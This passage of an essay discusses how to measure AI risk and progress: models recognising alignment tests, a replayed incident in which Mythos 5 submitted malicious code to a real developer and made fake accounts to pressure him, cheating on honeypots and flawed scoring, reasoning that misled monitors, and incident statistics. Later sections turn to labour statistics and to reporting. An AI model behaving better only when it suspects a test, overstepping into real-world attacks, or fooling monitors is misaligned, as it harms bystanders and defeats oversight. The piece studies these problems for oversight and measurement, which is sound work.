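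In *Measuring alignment eval tells*, METR researchers Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026) had AI agents investigate 19 alignment evaluations and 36 capability evaluations to see how recognisable the tests are. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a honeypot (a deliberate temptation to misbehave). This is more worrying than a general suspicion of being tested, because a model that can pick out the alignment tests can behave well in those alone. Any accuracy figure for such guesses needs a baseline, since always answering "capability" would be right 65% of the time with this mix of tests.

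A model that often recognises tests may not change its behaviour much as a result. Anthropic scores its audit transcripts for signs that awareness of a test shaped a real choice by the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts showed such signs for Claude Mythos 5.2, against 32% to 36% for three earlier models. It criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction.

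A small experiment shows how someone could estimate it. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, ran two Claude models in a honeypot with and without an opening line announcing that the environment measured agents' behaviour:

| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The right-hand column shows cheating falling by 87% from one version to the next, while the other column shows a fall of 40%. Even the 40% may overstate the improvement, because Fable 5.2 could have recognised the honeypot unaided. On a set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5. But it also cheated on an ordinary programming task with flawed scoring, and peralice thought it exploited weak scoring about as much as Opus 5.5 did. The work took a couple of days, and its author calls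 it very tentative. If the result holds up, honeypots no longer represent the situations in which this model cheats.

### Replaying a real incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave several of them a cybersecurity exercise in which they had to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and some safety filters off. Its technical report, quoted by the blogger Willison, lists 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took such action in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber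 test* reports that the maintainer refused the code and that AISI found no resulting harm.

Mythos 5 had described its human targets as simulated. To find out whether that explained its conduct, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident:

1. On long tasks, models work from a summary of their progress so far. The researchers produced the summary for the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted the code.
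2. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the internet was real.
3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns while a simulator supplied the responses, so nothing reached the outside world.
4. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person and fall outside the exercise.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it kept attacking in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section that told it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models showed a similar gap between their answers and their behaviour. An indicator based on models' answers to ethical questions would therefore have been falsely reassuring about most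 of these models.

Opus 5.5 was the exception and never attacked in the replay. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected that it was in an alignment test.

They then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios of the same general kind:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
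| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The two zeros at the bottom mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly cited obstacles, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might well have gone further.

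The researchers say they can't confidently credit better alignment for the fall from 60% for Mythos 5 to almost nothing for Anthropic's later models. Mythos 5 considered the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, and the later models did so much more often. For GPT-6 Astra, the result could instead overstate misalignment. It stated in 89% of runs that the responses it received were fabricated, and a model that thinks nobody real is involved may misbehave in ways it otherwise wouldn't.

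Anthropic built its own simulation of a similar incident. Mythos 5 took severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 each did so in roughly 30%. Mythos 5 did worst in both tests, but it misbehaved less than three times as often as Opus 5 in Anthropic's test and 60 times as often in AISI's. I put much more weight on the ranking than on the size of the improvement.

Testers can narrow the gap between tests and ordinary use. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) explores real conversations as an alternative to invented prompts that models may recognise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would sabotage safety research and whether they could tell a test from real use. A misbehaviour rate is much easier to interpret when it is reported with how well the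 model can tell the two apart.

### What an incident count measures

Incidents outside simulations avoid some of these problems, but a count of them has its own invariance conditions:

reported incidents = exposure × rate × chance of detection

Exposure is the amount of AI activity in which an incident could happen. For public reports there is a further factor, the chance that whoever detects an incident discloses it. Suppose that in two successive years everyone discloses what they find:

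| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent tasks | 10 million | 20 million |
| Incidents per million tasks | 4 | 2 |
| Actual incidents | 40 | 40 |
| Chance of detection | 25% | 50% |
| Reported incidents | 10 | 20 |

Reports double even though the underlying rate has halved. If there were less monitoring in the second year, reports could fall while the rate rose.

Anthropic's disclosures show how heavily an incident rate depends on which transcripts are searched. On 30 July 2026 the company reported that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The scan had missed some transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, dating from January, while assembling records for METR. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. The apparent rate fell about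 2,500-fold, from 21 per million transcripts (three in 141,000) to 0.008 per million (four in 481 million), because the wider search included a great deal of activity with little or no opportunity for such an incident.

Delays distort the most recent part of the series. UK AISI's incident ran from 25 to 28 July, and its *Incident Report* says the security team noticed unusual data transfers on the 28th. In another July case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" (Fortune, 2026, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*). A count published in August would have left out the false tip. Statisticians should therefore date incidents by when they happened and mark recent months as incomplete.

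Incident counts also need a fixed definition of an incident. When Opus 4.7 attacked the same target in four runs, Anthropic counted one incident. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined an attack that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Depending on the definition, that attack could count as one incident or about 700.

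Incident classifications also change. In July Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to operational failures, but it later concluded that the models' conduct was misaligned. That change would have added three to a count of misalignment incidents, even though no new incidents had occurred.

### Estimating the incidents nobody found

Two detectors that work independently can give an estimate of what both missed. Suppose one finds 40 incidents, the other finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The second detector caught 12 of the first one's 40, or 30%. If it catches 30% of all incidents, its own 30 imply a total of 100:

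estimated total = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The two lists contain 58 different incidents, so about 42 of an estimated 100 remain undetected. The estimated total is sensitive to the overlap between the lists, and would be 150 with 8 incidents in common or 75 with 16.

The method underestimates the total if both detectors miss the same kind of incident. Suppose there are 100 incidents, 50 of them conspicuous. One detector catches 80% of the conspicuous ones and the other independently catches 60%, but neither catches any of the rest. They again find 40 and 30, but now with 24 in common, so the formula gives a total of 50. The large overlap suggests thorough detection, even though neither detector can find the other 50 incidents.

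Anthropic's wide search found all four of the incidents it already knew about. This is only weak evidence that the search catches most incidents, because a search that missed half of them would still find all four one time in 16. Both of the company's searches also relied on AI to read transcripts, so they could share a weakness. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. It would be better to pair a transcript search with evidence that doesn't depend on the model's account of what it was doing, such as the kind of network monitoring that alerted AISI, or complaints from the people affected.

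### Signals that might last longer

The severity of confirmed harm is a useful indicator because a real victim's losses don't depend on whether the model suspected a test. Measuring it requires a fixed scale, victims who notice the harm, and investigators who can trace the cause. It is a lagging indicator, as are exploited software vulnerabilities, and it also depends on luck and other people's defences. AISI's worst case caused no known harm because a developer said no. In Anthropic's Mythos 5 incident, 15 systems installed the malicious package and the model used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database. A record of confirmed harm therefore needs a separate list of near misses alongside it.

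Average time to detection can rise because monitoring has improved. If a company has found nine incidents after two days each, and a better search then finds one that is 200 days old, its average rises from two days to about 22. The share of known incidents that the company detected within, say, 30 days is easier to interpret, provided the company revises past figures whenever it finds an old incident. Neither measure includes undetected incidents.

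Review coverage is the share of AI actions that a human or a trusted system checks. Suppose human reviewers check half of all actions and catch 80% of the bad ones they see. If a company replaces them with an automated monitor that checks every action and catches 40% of the bad ones, coverage doubles but the share of bad actions caught stays at 40%. To keep the figure informative, the company needs to test regularly what reviewers catch and report a separate rate for actions that could do serious damage, because routine file-reading can otherwise dominate the total. It should also distinguish checks made before an action takes effect from those made afterwards. Anthropic reports that its live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents.

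Permissions are what an AI system can do without asking, such as spend money, publish software or reach the internet. They are a good measure of exposure, and a model can't lower that measure by behaving well in a test. But the official list of permissions has to match what the system can reach. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, the models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Someone therefore has to test the limits regularly. Even an accurate list becomes less informative as models improve, because a more capable model can do more with the same permission.

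Legible written reasoning is valuable while models still reveal their plans in it. Järviniemi and colleagues call it crucial to understanding the AISI incident. It stays informative only if it reflects what drives the model's actions, and training can weaken that link. METR's *Fine-tuning experiments on CoT controllability* (2026) measured how well four models could follow instructions about the form of their reasoning. A small amount of training raised their average success on unfamiliar tasks from 2.9% to 8.8%, which is still low but shows that training can increase models' control over the form of their reasoning.

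Reasoning can also be readable but wrong. Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, though human programmers who use such assistants keep these files too. Every clearly invalid argument that the AISI researchers identified favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and that conclusion would have allowed the model to carry on. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. The reasoning also helped to mislead the monitor in the Mythos 5 incident, so a useful check is whether a monitor that reads the reasoning catches more than one that sees only the actions.

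### Risks that may have no usable frequency

None of these signals gives the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. A decade without one has a probability of about 90% if the annual risk is 1% and 99% if it is 0.1%, so ten quiet years would hardly help distinguish the two risks. Ruling out a 1% annual risk with 95% confidence would take about 300 years without a catastrophe under constant conditions, but developers replace their models within months.

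Engineers often estimate the risk of rare accidents by counting the smaller failures that could lead to them. Suppose there are ten serious incidents a year, each of which must get past three safeguards to cause a catastrophe, and each safeguard fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the expected number of catastrophes is 10 × 0.1³ = 0.01 a year, or one every 100 years. But if an incident that gets past the first safeguard has a 50% chance of getting past each of the others, the expected rate is one every four years. The misleading reasoning in the Mythos 5 case is a reason to expect some dependence between safeguard failures, but nobody has enough data to estimate how much.

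The calculation also covers only catastrophes that begin with such incidents. In each of the four cases Anthropic investigated, a single model was recklessly pursuing a task that people had given it, and the company found no attempt to evade oversight. The frequency of such incidents is some evidence about recklessness, but very little about a model that behaves well until misbehaviour would succeed, because such a model would produce the same clean record as a safe one.

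## Building and maintaining a set of indicators

Every indicator has a blind spot, so anyone with a real decision to make needs several, and should choose them in this order:

1. Name the decision and the target quantity. "How advanced is AI?" is too vague. A government might instead ask whether to spend its next $1 billion on inspecting AI companies' research, supporting displaced workers or containing a financial crisis.
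2. Write down each invariance condition. Manning and Mance, in *Recent Developments in Current Employment Statistics*, explain that a new American firm takes at least a year to enter the monthly payroll survey. Until then, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) estimates jobs at new firms partly from past patterns. A wave of AI companies with hardly any staff would break those patterns.
3. Choose measures that would fail for different reasons. If people stop answering surveys, both of the main US employment surveys suffer, but unemployment insurance records don't.
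4. State in advance what each reading would mean.
5. Match the frequency to the pace of change. BLS first put US job growth in July 2023 at 187,000, then revised it to 157,000, 236,000, 184,000 and, after 18 months, 148,000, according to GAO's *Federal Statistics* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office. Waiting 18 months is tolerable for history but useless for METR's time horizon, which would grow about 18-fold in that time.
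6. Run old and new measures together before switching.
7. Set a rule for retiring a measure. For example, testers might stop using a test to compare models once the upper confidence limit exceeds three times the estimate. METR's January 2026 task suite would have reached that point with Claude Opus 4.6.

People most often skip the fourth step. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) describes a 2025 workshop where experts who expected fast progress and those who expected slow progress could each explain away the other side's evidence. When models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, one side could see this as a lasting limit and the other as a software problem that would soon disappear. If both sides had written down the score they expected models to reach in a year, at least one might have had to change its mind.

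AI companies have the same problem. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Anthropic publishes figures on AI's role in its research but hasn't proposed thresholds at which those figures would trigger limits.

### Three futures and six indicators

Suppose the government with $1 billion to spend considers three futures. In a research surge, AI research speeds up but the wider economy barely changes. In wide automation, AI takes over work in most industries. In an investment collapse, funding dries up while AI capability continues to grow. The table gives the expected direction of six indicators, and an invented probability that each reaches a threshold the government has set in advance:

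| Indicator and threshold | Research surge | Wide automation | Investment collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing needed for a fixed test score: falls twice as fast as before | Much faster fall, 80% | Somewhat faster fall, 40% | Usual fall, 20% |
| Human hours for a fixed set of ordinary jobs: down 10% in a year | Flat, 10% | Down, 80% | Slightly down, 20% |
| Orders for AI chips: down by half | Up, 5% | Up, 5% | Down, 80% |
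| AI share prices: down by a third | Uncertain, 20% | Uncertain, 20% | Down, 80% |
| Young people's jobs in exposed occupations: gap with other jobs widens | Little change, 30% | Wider, 70% | Uncertain, 40% |
| Real GDP growth: above 4% | Little change, 10% | Up, 40% | Down, 5% |

A likelihood ratio is the probability of a reading in one future divided by its probability in another. A 10% fall in human hours is eight times as likely under wide automation as in a research surge (80% / 10%), and four times as likely as in an investment collapse.

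If the three futures are equally likely beforehand, and the readings are independent within each future, the best pair is human hours and chip orders:

| Hours fall? | Chip orders halve? | Research surge | Wide automation | Investment collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | **85.5%** | 19% | 16% |
| Yes | No | 9.5% | **76%** | 4% |
| No | Yes | 4.5% | 1% | **64%** |
| Yes | Yes | 0.5% | 4% | **16%** |

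Someone who always picks the future in bold will be right about 80% of the time. With the next best pairs of indicators, accuracy is 72%. With GDP and young people's jobs, which governments and researchers already track, it is only 48%, not much better than the 33% from guessing. Adding share prices to chip orders leaves accuracy at 58%, because neither indicator separates a research surge from wide automation.

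But the winning pair can't distinguish a research surge from a fourth future in which AI stalls and little changes, because the only evidence it gives of a surge is the apparent absence of other changes. The government therefore also needs the first indicator, the computing required to reach a fixed score. If that indicator has a 10% chance of reaching its threshold in the fourth future, reaching it favours a research surge over a stall by 8 to 1.

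Treating correlated indicators as independent evidence leads to overconfidence. Suppose three indices of AI shares all fall by a third, and each fall, taken alone, is four times as likely in an investment collapse as in a research surge. One fall then turns even odds into an 80% probability of a collapse. Multiplying the three ratios as if the falls were independent gives 64 to 1, or 98%. If the indices always move together, the probability is still 80%. If they are less closely correlated, the weight of the second fall depends on how likely it is in each scenario *given the first*. If that probability is 95% in a collapse and 90% in a surge, the second fall multiplies the odds by only 1.06.

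### Extending a scale beyond its instrument

Testers can link an old capability test to its successor through shared questions or models, but the history of thermometers shows that such a link can go badly wrong. New York University's lecture notes *Inventing Temperature* summarise the philosopher Hasok Chang's book on this history.

On an expedition to Siberia between 1733 and 1743, Johann Gmelin recorded −120°F on a mercury thermometer. The mercury had frozen and shrunk, so the thermometer still gave a reading but no longer measured the temperature. In 1781–82 Thomas Hutchins placed a mercury thermometer inside a cylinder of mercury. The outer mercury froze first, so he could read the thermometer while the mercury inside it was still liquid, and he got about −40°F.

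Mercury fails at the hot end too. It boils at about 670°F, well below the temperature of a pottery kiln, as Linda Hall Library's *Josiah Wedgwood* explains. In 1782 Wedgwood, a potter, introduced a scale based on how much small pieces of clay shrank in the heat. To connect it to Fahrenheit, he used the expansion of silver, which overlapped with mercury at lower temperatures and with clay at higher ones. He concluded that

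°F = 1,077 + 130 × degrees Wedgwood

Silver melted at 28 degrees on Wedgwood's scale, which converts to 4,717°F, while the modern value is about 1,763°F. Changing the conversion factor from 130 to 24.5 Fahrenheit degrees per Wedgwood degree would correct the figure for silver. But it would put the melting point of cast iron, 130 degrees Wedgwood, at about 4,260°F, roughly twice the modern value. No single conversion factor could fix the scale, because the clay didn't shrink evenly.

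Chang says an extended scale should agree with the old instrument where their ranges overlap, and fit whatever people already know about the new range. Wedgwood's critics used other methods, such as air thermometers, the expansion of platinum and the melting of ice. Each was about as poorly established as his, but they agreed with one another much better. Such agreement is good evidence if the methods work on different principles, because they are then less likely to share an error. In 1837 Claude Pouillet confirmed the freezing point of mercury with an electrical thermometer that he had checked against an air thermometer, and six alcohol thermometers agreed to within half a degree Celsius.

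If a single model is used to link two sets of programming tasks, an error in that link can distort the new scale. Testers should run several models on both sets, then check the new scale against a different kind of measure, such as expert judgments of completed projects. If the results disagree at the top of the scale, testers should publish two separate scales.

### Running two surveys at once

BLS plans to let households answer its monthly employment survey online. People may answer questions about job-hunting differently on a screen than to an interviewer, which could change the unemployment rate even if the labour market stayed the same. BLS's *Report to the Appropriations Committees on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026) proposes running a second survey of 45,000 households alongside the official one for about 18 months. With two months of data, the second survey could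 detect a difference of 0.25 percentage points in the unemployment rate. A similar parallel survey of 12,000 households before the last major redesign, in 1994, helped reassure users that later changes in the figures were real.

The plan would cost about $60 million a year. That seems worthwhile for such an important number, but the overlap has to begin while the old survey still works.

### Keeping the data coming

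The household survey's response rate fell from 87% to 69% between 2015 and 2025, and the employer survey's fell from 62% to 42%, according to GAO. Each person who answers the household survey now represents about 3,500 people, up from 2,100 twenty years ago. BLS says a net change of fewer than 50 responses could move the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points.

Falling response rates also bias a survey if the people who don't answer differ from those who do. Suppose unemployment is 4% among those who respond and 6% among those who don't. With 87% responding, the true rate is 4.3%, and with 69% responding it is 4.6%. The survey reports 4% both times and misses the increase. GAO found that studies of the household survey had detected little bias of this kind, but none covered the years after 2021. BLS had not released its assessments of the employer survey.

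Under US government guidelines, agencies should plan a bias analysis when they expect a response rate below 80% (BLS, *CPS Response Rates*), which is a good example of a trigger set in advance. Precision targets are less reassuring because agencies can loosen them. In April 2025, BLS raised the smallest monthly change in the unemployment rate that the survey must be able to detect from 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points, because it expected to miss the old target. Agencies sometimes have to loosen a target, but they should keep reporting performance against the old one too.

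Because of the government shutdown from 1 October to 12 November 2025, BLS did not collect October's household survey and said it would not do so later, so there is no official unemployment rate for that month. The survey's response rate fell by almost five percentage points between September and November. The Atlanta Fed's *More Than Missing Data* (2026) suggests that households may have received less of the usual advance contact.

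The damage to the consumer price index lasted longer. BLS's *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index* explains that each group of rented homes reports every six months. October's group had last reported in April, so BLS carried its April rents forward. Suppose rents rose by 0.3% every month:

- In October 2025, measured rents don't change, so the rent index falls 0.3% below its true level and stays there until the same group reports again.
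- In April 2026, BLS divides a full year's increase by six instead of twelve. Measured rents rise by 0.6%, which corrects the level.
- From November 2026 to March 2027, annual rent inflation looks about 0.3 points too high, because the index was too low a year earlier.

BLS could have estimated October's rents from recent trends, but it followed its existing rule, partly because people might have seen a last-minute change as manipulation. That was sensible, since users who know the rule can correct for its effects.

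Suspicion of official statistics was already high. On 1 August 2025, President Trump fired the BLS commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, after a weak jobs report with large downward revisions, and claimed the numbers were rigged. *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* (Mutikani, 2026) reports that there has been no evidence of manipulation and that BLS kept publishing bad news. The commissioner doesn't produce the job estimates and doesn't see them until shortly before release, according to the American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025).

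Even so, the firing may have cost the economy far more than the BLS budget of $704 million. *The Value of Reliable Statistics* (Bloom, Groshen and colleagues, 2026) compares newspaper coverage of economic uncertainty in the weeks before and after the firing, and estimates that the rise in uncertainty cost roughly $20 billion in output. This figure is very rough, because the bad jobs report came out on the day of the firing and could have raised uncertainty by itself.

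The new commissioner, Brett Matsumoto, promised that career staff would approve any change in methods and that BLS would announce it beforehand. This promise is a useful safeguard against political interference, but it doesn't protect against shortages. By the start of 2026, more than a third of senior posts at BLS were vacant, and the agency had stopped publishing about 350 producer price indexes.

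AI agents that pose as human respondents are a newer threat to online surveys. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent whose survey answers were as coherent and plausible as a person's. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that existing detectors easily caught simple AI use but did little better than chance against agents that imitated a whole person. Combining several behavioural clues improved detection considerably.

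Researchers disagree about how often this happens outside experiments. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood overstates the danger and confuses separate risks. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers a study that found AI chatbots weren't yet infiltrating online surveys. Both works have authors employed by Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants and so has an interest in the answer. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) reports the mildly encouraging finding that AI agents often identified themselves and declined to answer surveys meant for people.

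A small share of AI-generated answers can badly distort survey estimates of rare events. Suppose 2% of people have lost a job to AI, but AI agents supply 5% of the survey answers and say yes half the time. The estimate would be 4.4%, more than double the true rate. Official surveys are safer because statisticians choose the households, so an agent can't sign up, though a household member could still ask an agent to fill in the online form. Indicators that rely on paid volunteers, such as the estimates of what Facebook is worth to its users, are the most exposed.

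### Who reports and who checks

For AI companies' internal research, the evidence comes almost entirely from what they choose to release, according to Toner and colleagues. There are three ways to get numbers out of them:

| Route | Who can check the numbers | Who has reason to shape them |
|---|---|---|
| Public reporting | Anyone, but usually without the underlying data | The company, to attract customers and avoid regulation |
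| Confidential reporting to government | Officials with legal access and enough expertise | The company; officials who want to justify a policy |
| Third-party assessment | The assessor, as far as the company allows | The company, by limiting access; an assessor who wants to be invited back |

Chan and colleagues expect companies with strong results to publish them voluntarily and companies with weak results to leave some out. They recommend confidential reporting for sensitive figures, such as how a company divides its computing power and how often AI systems try to subvert research. Governments could then publish totals for the industry. Totals protect secrets only if enough companies take part. If only two do, each can subtract its own figure from the total to learn the other's. Totals can also conceal a single company that is pulling far ahead.

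Outsiders can estimate some quantities, such as research headcount and computing, without a company's help. These estimates are less precise, but the company can't easily edit them. Toner and colleagues suggest that companies also disclose the gap between the best model they use internally and the best one they sell. If the gap grew, outsiders would know that public tests were falling behind.

The most convincing check compares a report with records that someone else collected for another purpose. Every year, BLS compares its payroll estimates with unemployment insurance records covering about 97% of jobs. In February 2026, it lowered its employment figure for March 2025 by 0.5% as a result. There is no equivalent check on AI companies' reports yet. An inspector could compare the computing a company reports with its electricity bills and chip purchases, and interview randomly chosen staff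 about incidents.

A reasonable arrangement would use all three routes. Companies would publish a few standard figures and give regulators the details in confidence. An assessor whom the companies neither choose nor pay would check a sample of both.

### A few measures or a broad dashboard

Chan and colleagues argue that their metrics work best in combination, because each can make up for another's weaknesses. If AI takes part in more high-stakes decisions while defects in its work increase, the combination is more worrying than either trend alone. A broad set of metrics might also reveal something nobody expected.

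But a dashboard makes it easy to pick the evidence after seeing the data. With 30 series, someone who believes in any of the three futures can probably find a few that support it. Series that look separate may also share a cause, as several in Stanford's tracker do. Every series also needs people to check its invariance conditions, test its replacement and defend its funding, and few agencies could afford a $60 million parallel survey for each one.

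Analysts would do better to keep a core of three to five measures with thresholds set in advance, and a larger archive that nobody scores. If something in the archive looks alarming, they should investigate it and perhaps add it to the core, with a threshold that applies only to future readings. Otherwise, the unusual reading that drew their attention would also count as confirmation.
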